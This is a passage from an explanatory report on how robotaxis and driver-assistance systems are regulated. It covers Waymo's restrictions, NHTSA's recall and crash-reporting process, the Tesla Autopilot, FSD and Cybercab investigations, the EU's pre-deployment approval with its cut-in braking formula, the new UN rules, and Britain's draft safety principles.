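| **Trigger** | A rise in cars passing stopped buses, autumn 2025 | One empty car that drove into a flooded section, 20 April 2026 | Seven cars that entered lanes under construction, 18 May 2026 |
| **Restriction** | None in the filing; Waymo refused the district's request | Same day, at times and places with a raised risk of flooding | Next day, on motorway driving |
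| **End of restriction** | – | Still in force when Waymo filed the recall, with a final remedy in development | From 25 June, after new software |

Waymo responded to the floods with weather controls and changes to its maps, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The roadworks case resembles the school bus one more closely, because a first correction had already fallen short. After cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. After the new incidents in May, it restricted motorway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It kept that restriction in place for more than five weeks.

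There are reasons to treat the cases differently. A mistake at motorway speed is more likely to kill. A car kept off the motorway can also still carry passengers on other roads, whereas the district wanted the whole Austin service to stop. Waymo may also have become more cautious after the problems with the buses. But the restrictions show that a company can take its cars off some roads within a day, long before it understands a fault well enough to correct it.

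The least disruptive precaution would have been to make Waymo's cars wait whenever they detected a school bus's flashing lights or extended arm, until the bus folded in its arm and left. Waymo could also have required a second assistant to confirm any instruction to move sooner. This would not have closed any street, and most waits would have lasted only a minute or two, though some cars would have been held up behind a bus with a faulty light. On 12 January, a second assistant would have had the chance to correct the first one's answer before the car drove on.

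## Recalls and crash reports in the United States, and the Tesla investigations

Federal law does not require NHTSA to examine an ADS before it carries passengers, which is why the agency learned from a television report that a Waymo car had driven round a school bus. The American system mostly finds and corrects defects in vehicles already on the road. The system's longest test so far involves Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot is driver assistance, so a human was responsible for supervising it in every Autopilot crash described below.

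### What the manufacturer certifies

Under self-certification, a car maker decides how to check that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. NHTSA buys some vehicles after they go on sale and tests them.

None of the federal standards tests whether an ADS can drive. This leaves no gap for a conventional car, because the federal government regulates the vehicle and the state tests the driver. In a robotaxi, however, the ADS is the driver and is part of the vehicle. A company could meet every federal standard with software that ignores red lights, and NHTSA would then have to treat the software as a safety defect.

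### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA can act against any defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if no standard covers it. This includes defects in software that nobody foresaw, but the agency has to gather the evidence, which it does through several kinds of inquiry.

| Step | What NHTSA does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | Decides whether an outsider's allegation deserves an investigation | Tesla robotaxis in school zones, October 2026 |
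| Preliminary evaluation | Collects complaints, crash reports and the company's answers | Tesla's Full Self-Driving and traffic law, October 2025 |
| Engineering analysis | Tests vehicles and studies the crashes in depth | Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, March 2026 |
| Recall query | Examines whether a recall has fixed the defect | Autopilot, April 2024; Waymo and school buses, November 2026 |
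| Audit query | Checks compliance with standards or reporting duties | Tesla's Cybercab, September 2026 |

*U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* (Shepardson, 2022) explains that NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. Manufacturers usually file the recall themselves, often after the agency has shown them its findings. If a company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, but it may then have to prove the defect in court. Both sides therefore have a reason to negotiate over the remedy.

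Many investigations end without a recall. In February 2022, NHTSA began examining reports that Teslas were braking for no apparent reason. It collected reports on about 25,900 cars, found no crashes, and closed the case almost four and a half years later, in July 2026, without any action by Tesla.

### The crash-reporting order

Before 2021, NHTSA relied on complaints, news stories and general reports from manufacturers to learn of crashes involving automation. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required manufacturers and operators of vehicles with an ADS or level 2 driver assistance to report certain crashes. The agency issued the order under its power to demand information, so the order sets no minimum level of safety.

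A crash is reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This includes crashes in which driver assistance switched off just before impact. In 16 crashes that NHTSA studied, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, on average.

The agency amended the order in April 2025, and the changes took effect on 16 June. A crash is "serious" in the table if someone died or was taken to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle needed a tow.

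| Crash | Original order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, with an ADS | Report within one day, update after ten | Report within five days |
| Serious, with driver assistance | Report within one day, update after ten | Report within five days, but a tow is no longer enough by itself |
| Minor, with an ADS | Monthly report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
| Minor, with driver assistance | No report | No report |

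The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash. The law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the new administration kept the order's basic structure and significantly eased some duties, although some people had expected it to repeal the order. No longer requiring reports of the smallest scrapes saves paperwork but also loses some early warnings. When NHTSA proposed to extend mandatory reporting, the magazine publisher and testing organisation Consumer Reports called it essential in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

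The data's main weakness is that the order does not require companies to report miles driven. Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 80 million miles and another has 10 in 5 million miles. The second company's crash rate is four times as high, but ranking the companies by number of crash reports would make the first look worse.

Companies also differ in how they find out about crashes. Tesla's cars report some automatically over the mobile network, while most of its competitors rely on customer complaints, so Tesla may report more crashes partly because it learns of more. Tesla still misses many crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and that only 18 per cent of the crashes police recorded in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. Tesla's published crash rates typically count only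 crashes with such deployments, which leaves out most minor collisions.

Some reports are also wrong or incomplete. According to NHTSA, companies have filed driver assistance crashes as ADS crashes and vice versa. Companies can also ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential, sometimes including the most useful part. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla with driver assistance on had stopped in a live traffic lane. Tesla redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes the same problem with three further reports. A report that a system was on does not show that it caused the crash, and readers can't judge for themselves when the description is redacted.

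The order is more useful for alerting NHTSA to possible safety problems than for measuring safety. Reports filed under it were the source of 510 of the 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed in the Autopilot investigation.

### Autopilot from the first crash to the recall

Autopilot combines steering that keeps the car in its lane with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front. NHTSA began investigating it because Teslas kept hitting fire engines, police cars and other vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) lists the crashes, the earliest in Culver City, California.

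| Date | Event | Time since the first listed crash |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | The Culver City crash | – |
| 13 August 2021 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of about 765,000 cars | 3 years 7 months |
| 8 June 2022 | It upgrades this to an engineering analysis of about 830,000 cars | 4 years 5 months |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla files recall 23V838, covering 2,031,220 cars | 5 years 11 months |
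| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA closes the investigation and opens a query into the remedy | 6 years 3 months |

Nearly six years passed between the first listed crash and the recall. Similar crashes accumulated one by one in different states for three years and seven months before the investigation started. The investigation took up the remaining two years and four months.

Counted from the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the recall took more than seven and a half years. In that crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA investigated at the time and closed the case without finding a defect. In July 2023, five months before the recall, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway in Warrenton, Virginia. That crash was also fatal.

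By June 2022, NHTSA had studied 16 collisions at accident scenes and roadworks. In those with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, during which a car at 65 mph covers about 230 metres. The agency had detailed data for 11 of the crashes, and none of the drivers in those took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

However, all 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, and nine had received no alert until the last minute before the crash. They had mostly complied with the car's monitoring system, which checked for hands on the wheel, but a driver can keep her hands there while looking at something else.

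Tesla's manual told drivers to pay attention, so the company could argue that inattentive drivers had misused the product. NHTSA answered that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. This principle is important for driver assistance because without it, a manufacturer could make a system that encourages people to stop watching the road and then blame drivers for every crash.

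### What NHTSA counted

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary, covers the agency's review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency found its pattern of concern in 467 of them.

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **In the pattern** | **467** | **13** |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
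| Car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| **Outside the pattern** | **489** | **16** |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| An early version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes in the pattern killed 14 people. NHTSA says foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least those 13. The full total of 29 fatal crashes includes at least 11 in which another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated. NHTSA did not show that Autopilot alone caused any of the crashes.

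The evidence about drivers' attention is stronger than the crash totals. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the impact. Even without data on miles driven, this shows that many drivers were not supervising the car.

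This evidence does not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, since people who drive without assistance also look away. Finding out would require comparing crash rates on similar roads with Autopilot on and off, and NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data left the true rate uncertain. NHTSA was not legally required to settle that question. It compared Tesla's design with those of other manufacturers and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a permissive system. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

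### Did the recall work?

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024). NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

- an optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, so that overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
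- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on;
- a week's suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger warning text, placed higher on the screen in two models.

None of this kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for. About a quarter of the 106 crashes that NHTSA had analysed most closely by 2022 seemed to result mainly from drivers using Autopilot in places or conditions where the manual warned of its limits. Fortune (2022) reported that other car makers restricted their systems to limited-access divided highways, and that the NTSB had recommended confining Autopilot to places where it could operate safely. In effect, the NTSB wanted Tesla to enforce an operational design domain, but in its remedy Tesla instead asked drivers to be more careful outside that domain.

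NHTSA opened its query the day it closed the investigation. It had already found 20 crashes of the three types in cars with the new software. Staff at its test centre covered the driver-monitoring camera and could detect no difference between when the warnings began before the recall and after it. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

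The 20 crashes are harder to interpret than the test. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or roughly 17 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is between four and five a month, an apparent drop of about three-quarters. But the later count was preliminary, and cars received the remedy at different times. Drivers might also have used Autopilot less once it gave them more warnings. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, which the crash-reporting order does not require.

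The agency also asked why Tesla had left some related updates out of the recall. One of them aimed to reduce crashes on wet roads, and loss of grip accounted for 31 per cent of the crashes in the pattern. An update issued outside a recall may reach drivers just as fast, but the company does not have to declare a defect, describe its cause or report how many cars have received the update.

By January 2026, Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that need a visit to a garage come close to that rate. The figure measures only how many cars have the software, and the query into whether the software works still appears to be open more than two and a half years after it began.

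### The Full Self-Driving investigations

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also a driver-assistance system. NHTSA has two main investigations into how it drives, and a third into how Tesla reports crashes.

The first investigation concerns glare, fog, dust and other conditions that obscure a camera's view. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was poor. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. Chakraborty (2026) put the number of cars under investigation at 3.2 million.

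In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the problem or alert the driver until just before the impact. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, and the company started work on an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that limits in how it labelled its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

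The second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The agency repeats that the driver remains fully responsible, then asks whether the software leaves the driver enough time to act. A driver who is watching carefully can stop a car that creeps towards a red light, but has much less chance if the car waits correctly and then suddenly sets off, as some of the cars apparently did.

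The investigation has moved slowly, partly because of the volume of records. NHTSA sent Tesla its questions in December 2025 and asked for answers by 19 January 2026. It extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February after Tesla said it was responding to three large requests at once and still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). In September 2026, ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) reported that both investigations were continuing, as was the third, into Tesla's apparent failure to report crashes promptly.

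### The Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so nobody inside can supervise or take over. Its driving system is an automated driving system (ADS). Passenger rides began in Austin on 3 September 2026. News of a federal examination came the next day, although NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) gives the opening date as 3 September.

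A company can apply for an exemption to leave out equipment that federal standards require. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* that exemptions cover only a small number of vehicles a year and that Tesla has not announced one for the Cybercab. Tesla certified the car itself, and NHTSA wants to know how much that certification relied on Tesla deciding that certain standards did not apply.

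Tesla may have a reasonable legal argument, since a rule about where the driver's mirror goes makes little sense in a car with no driver. The Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for automated vehicles. But under self-certification, Tesla could act on its own reading of the law and start carrying passengers before NHTSA had examined that reading. If the agency disagrees, it will have to challenge a service that people already use.

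The audit covers the vehicle's equipment and paperwork, not its driving. On 23 September, NHTSA received a separate petition from a member of the public, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four alleged incidents and no crashes. The agency must decide whether to grant the petition and investigate. Compliance with speed limits near schools is an obvious thing to test before launch, but no federal rule required Tesla to show anyone the results of such a test.

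### Is NHTSA too slow?

In a public letter of February 2021, before the Autopilot investigation began, the NTSB criticised NHTSA's willingness to let manufacturers define safety and urged it to set specific requirements. *The Road to Optimal Safety*, a law review article (Fodouop, 2023), takes up this criticism and warns that NHTSA could become a "tombstone agency", a nickname that critics gave the aviation regulator for acting only after people had died.

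Fodouop finds even the 2021 order inadequate. Driverless cars record enormous amounts of data, yet NHTSA asked companies to type a description of each crash into a form. The article proposes "crash-adaptive regulation", in which NHTSA would use the data from each crash to reconstruct it in simulation and update its safety standards accordingly. Every company would have to meet standards that reflected every company's failures. This would be an improvement on a recall, which binds only the company that had the crash.

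The proposal is still reactive, though, because the process starts only after a crash. It would shorten the time between the first crash and the remedy, but it would not prevent the first crash. It would also make NHTSA depend on simulations, which have the weaknesses described earlier, and on staff who can run them.

The deaths in the article are good evidence that NHTSA was slow to deal with inattentive drivers, but weak evidence about robotaxis. The article cites ten deaths in crashes caused by automated driving systems (ADS) in the five years before the order, but attributes about 80 per cent of such crashes to Autopilot, which is not an ADS. That share comes from 25 of 31 crashes that NHTSA was then investigating, so it reflects which crashes the agency chose to examine as well as how many Teslas were on the road.

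Defenders of the present system can point to cases where flexibility worked. Tesla has a feature that lets an owner summon a parked car by phone, and some of the cars bumped into things. Tesla released several software updates that improved detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, and NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026 because the incidents were few and minor (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). A formal standard for summoning cars would have taken far longer to write and might have been out of date by the time it was finished. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla had acted on the problem there before NHTSA opened its investigation into them.

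Fodouop also accepts that strict rules can cause deaths by delaying safer cars, but that argument applies weakly to Autopilot. Better driver monitoring would not have kept the cars off the market, and other manufacturers already had it. Flexibility is easiest to defend when the harm is minor and the company corrects it quickly. With Autopilot, people were dying, the remedy took years, and Tesla had a large say in what it contained.

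### Moves towards review in advance

California already requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts this with more permissive rules in Arizona and Texas. Applicants mostly describe and vouch for their own systems, so the permit process did not reveal the faults in Uber's or Cruise's software, but it did allow the department to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

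In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a federal programme called AV STEP. It would have let companies volunteer much more information about their driving systems, including independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management, in return for a clearer route to exemptions from standards written for human drivers. NHTSA does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The new administration set out its own framework in April 2025. According to Mondaq, its first two actions were to amend the crash-reporting order and widen an exemption programme. ASA (2025), a trade association for repair shops, reports that the exemption programme had covered only foreign-made vehicles and that the change opened it to American ones.

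A company with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary programme. To encourage companies to join, AV STEP offered exemptions, which a maker of cars without steering wheels would presumably want. The Cybercab weakens that incentive, because a company doesn't need an exemption if it can certify such a car itself or if the government removes the rules about pedals and mirrors. Updating those rules makes sense, but the exemption application is the only point at which a company must persuade NHTSA before deploying such a car. Unless something replaces it, updating the rules will reduce the review that driverless cars receive.

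The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, introduced in the House of Representatives as H.R. 7390, could provide a replacement. It would require manufacturers to submit a safety case for their automated vehicles, allow more vehicles that do not meet the existing standards, and give federal rules on the design and performance of these systems precedence over state rules. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

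Requiring companies to submit a safety case would go well beyond the voluntary self-assessments that NHTSA relied on at the time of the Uber crash. How much it would prevent depends on what NHTSA does with the safety cases. If the agency can reject weak ones, it has a power close to approval, but if it only files them, it will mostly use them after a crash to check whether the company did what it had promised. Either way, NHTSA would need staff who can judge whether a safety case is sound, however well it is written.

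The other dispute is over what the states should regulate. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* that the federal government should define and certify the safety of the vehicles, while states control how they operate on their streets and learn from each other's experiments. That division is clear enough for human drivers but hard to apply to an ADS. If an ADS passes a stopped school bus, for example, it breaks a state traffic law, but the error is also a flaw in the vehicle's design. If a federal law took authority over such cases away from California, the state might lose the power it used against Cruise. NHTSA, which left Cruise's cars running while it opened an investigation, would then need a comparably quick way to take a fleet off the road.

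## Approval before deployment in the EU, the UN rules and Britain

A company that wants to run driverless vehicles in the European Union needs approval from a public authority before they enter service. The main rules are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022. They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area (such as robotaxis), vehicles that run between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two similar sets of rules, and Britain plans to add its own approval stage.

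### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer gives the authority a short description of the ADS, which becomes part of the approval, and a longer file on its design, its ODD and the measures that keep it safe. The detailed hazard analyses stay with the manufacturer, which must let inspectors read them. This protects trade secrets, but it means inspectors have to know which analyses to ask for.

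The regulation lets manufacturers choose their method of hazard analysis and gives fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis and STPA as examples. Engineers must work both from possible hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards, and they must consider mistakes by remote operators. Such a mistake sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin in January 2026. A written analysis might not have prevented this, but an EU inspector could have asked beforehand what the car would do if a remote operator gave it a wrong answer.

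The authority also audits the company. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, which lasts at most three years, and must arrange independent internal audits, for example every two years. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not correct immediately. Type approval covers vehicles entering service, so it would not have applied to the Uber prototype that killed Elaine Herzberg during testing. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan at the time, however, and would probably not have qualified for a certificate.

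### Scenarios and tests

The regulation divides the situations an ADS must handle into three groups.

| Scenario | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nominal** | Ordinary, foreseeable traffic | The car in front slows down | Follow, slow down or stop |
| **Critical** | Unexpected conditions, or a weakness in the design | Low sun dazzles a camera as someone crosses | Brake or steer to avoid a collision |
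| **Failure** | Part of the vehicle or the ADS breaks | A steering motor loses power | Carry on if that is safe, otherwise perform a minimal risk manoeuvre |

The manufacturer derives its scenarios from expert analysis and recorded data, and should include foreseeable values that do not appear in any database. The authority then spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical, whether the tests cover a reasonable range of scenarios, and whether the manufacturer built what it described.

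The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, because simulation alone is not enough for approval. It chooses details such as the vehicle's speed and the position of the target. In one test, the vehicle turns right, across the path of a cyclist riding straight on. In another, it meets a harmless object such as a small branch, and must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared. This test checks for the kind of false alarm that led Uber to delay emergency braking by a second.

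### When another vehicle cuts in

Some of the EU requirements are exact. Suppose a robotaxi is catching up with a slower car at a closing speed *v* when that car moves into its lane. The time to collision is the distance between them divided by *v*. The robotaxi must avoid a crash whenever this time is longer than

*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2,

where *β* is the braking rate, *ρ* the delay before the brakes start to work, and *τ* the time they take to reach full force.

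The formula follows from the distance the robotaxi needs. To lose a closing speed of *v* at the rate *β*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*β*, which is divided by *v* to give a time of *v*/2*β*. The gap also shrinks at full closing speed during the delay, which adds *ρ*. While the brakes build up, they slow the robotaxi at about half the full rate on average, which adds roughly *τ*/2.

Under the regulation, the limit for most vehicles is based on braking of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a build-up of 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the limit is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers have a longer limit, because they can't brake as hard without throwing people over.

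| Closing speed | Limit, belted passengers | Gap | Limit, standing or unbelted passengers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 seconds | 1.3 metres | 0.74 seconds | 2.1 metres |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 seconds | 7.9 metres | 1.90 seconds | 15.8 metres |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 seconds | 27 metres | 3.63 seconds | 61 metres |

A person who took one second to react and then braked just as hard would need 2.54 seconds at 60 km/h. In this situation, the EU therefore requires more than an attentive human driver could manage. But the rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

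The requirements for people crossing the road are less demanding. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a visible pedestrian crossing at no more than 5 km/h, or a visible cyclist at no more than 15 km/h. If the person is hidden, the vehicle only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h could hit a child at 30 km/h and still meet this requirement. A more general clause requires the vehicle to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but it sets no numerical standard.

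The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. It kept all these values for vehicles on the road but replaced them for valet parking, where the car must now avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria for this use. Such a strict rule is feasible because the cars move slowly and need little more than a metre to stop from 10 km/h. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest person the system has to detect, so an inspector should ask whether that includes a toddler sitting on the ground.

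### One death in ten million hours

A footnote in the EU regulation suggests an overall safety figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The Commission derived it from accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At an average speed of 25 mph, it equals one death in 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million miles. That is well under half the American rate of about 1.1 that Thierer and Watney used, although the two figures cover different roads and mixes of vehicles.

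Measuring risk per hour favours slow vehicles, because they travel fewer miles in each hour. A shuttle averaging 10 mph could cause one death per 100 million miles and still meet the criterion.

The March 2026 amendment did not change this figure either, but the figure is only indicative. Each manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the technology. It must show that, compared with human-driven vehicles, the ADS does not increase risk overall or in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. A manufacturer therefore cannot use a drop in rear-end collisions to offset a rise in collisions with cyclists.

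Small fleets drive too few hours to show whether a vehicle meets the figure. Until 2026, the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles capped registrations of any one type at 1,500 a year, and the March amendment lifted this cap only for valet parking. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove 3,000 hours in a year, they would cover 4.5 million hours. At the indicative rate, the expected number of deaths would be 0.45. A fleet three times as dangerous would still have about a one in four chance of causing no deaths that year.

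### After the vehicle enters service

After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help. It must report within a month if, for example, a vehicle operated outside its ODD or failed to reach a safe stop. Once a year, it must also show that its vehicles are performing as well as expected when they were approved.

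The annual report gives the number of events per hour or per kilometre, while the American crash-reporting order does not require mileage. EU vehicles must also record every request to a remote operator, every answer and the software version in use. With these records, an investigator could quickly reconstruct a case like the one in Austin.

The regulation is less clear about what a vehicle should do after hitting someone. The vehicle should aim to stop and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it can resume normal operation only once self-checks or an operator have confirmed that it is safe. The Cruise robotaxi pulled over as its minimal risk manoeuvre while a pedestrian was underneath it, and an authority that read this clause literally might have approved that vehicle.

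### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, in which governments negotiate common vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, both on self-driving vehicles. Both require a safety management system, a safety case, several kinds of testing and monitoring in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of the global text, which requires internal and external audits. Manufacturers can use simulation, track tests and road tests, but they must understand their simulators' limits and show that the simulators are credible. The vehicle also needs a recorder that protects safety data from tampering.

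Neither text relies much on numbers. The draft global text states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which no manufacturer could guarantee literally. The manufacturer has to explain in the safety case what this requirement means for a particular vehicle and how the evidence supports it.

There are good reasons for writing the rules this way. The same text has to cover a campus shuttle and a motorway lorry, and a braking limit that suits one could be wrong for the other. It also has to work in countries with type approval and those with self-certification. A fixed list of tests would encourage developers to tune their software to the list. But two authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

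The form of the UN text is a problem for the United States, where federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the text into its own regulations, though regulators may still use it as a guide to what counts as good evidence. China has announced national rules that build on the global text but are more detailed, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer that sells in all three markets may therefore have to satisfy three sets of rules.

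The two instruments belong to different treaties and bind countries differently. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) sets out the voting rules, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains what the global regulation requires countries to do.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement, which includes the United States |
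| **Vote** | Qualified majority | Consensus |
| **Effect** | Applies in countries that have not opted out, which recognise each other's approvals | Each country begins its own process to adopt some or all of the text, or explains in writing why it cannot |
| **Start** | 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object | Established by the June vote, but binds companies only through national rules |

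Published accounts differ on the start dates. UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. Before the vote, All About Industries wrote in *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* that it expected the global regulation to take effect immediately. Gardner (2026) wrote in *UN automated driving regulation* in July that the timing was not yet confirmed.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force in early December 2026. The forum voted on it in June, but a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The global text took effect "immediately" only in the formal sense that the vote established it. Manufacturers have no obligations under it until a country acts on it.

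According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), in March 2027 the forum may adopt guidance on how to apply both texts. Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect before then, so the first authorities to receive applications may have to interpret the rules without the guidance. The international motoring federation, the FIA, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

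### Britain's extra stage

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass two checks before it can drive itself on public roads. The first, type approval, covers the vehicle and the manufacturer's processes, and will use the UN regulation. The second, authorisation, assesses whether the vehicle can travel autonomously, "safely and legally", on British roads. American federal law has no equivalent of the second check.

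The Act continues to apply once the vehicles are in use. A regulator can demand safety data and impose sanctions. The Act also provides for independent investigation of incidents, though Stamp's doubts about the inspectors' independence remain. The transport secretary must assess each year how the authorised vehicles have performed and publish the conclusions.

The Act leaves the details of what counts as safe to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must prepare. Its aims are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, contains a draft statement with ten principles.

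Under the draft, a self-driving vehicle should:

- follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and stay under control at all times;
- predict hazards and respond to them, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably;
- interact safely with vulnerable road users and with the emergency services;
- drive itself only within the limits of its design, and suit the territory where it operates.

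The remaining principle is that the vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and not disproportionately increase the risk to any group. None of the ten principles sets a threshold that a vehicle must meet. The transport secretary has to "have particular regard" to them, which leaves room for judgement. How authorisation would work in practice was still undecided, and the department promised a separate consultation on it.

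### Why the government rejected a number

Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence or took part in public workshops wanted a numerical standard. Such a standard might require self-driving vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to perform as well as the safest group of drivers.

The Department for Transport gave several reasons for refusing. A company would need a huge amount of driving to prove it met such a target, and Britain has no self-driving vehicles in use at scale. Crash rates vary between types of road, and data problems in some police forces make local comparisons unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late, because the minister must decide on authorisation before the vehicles have driven enough to produce any.

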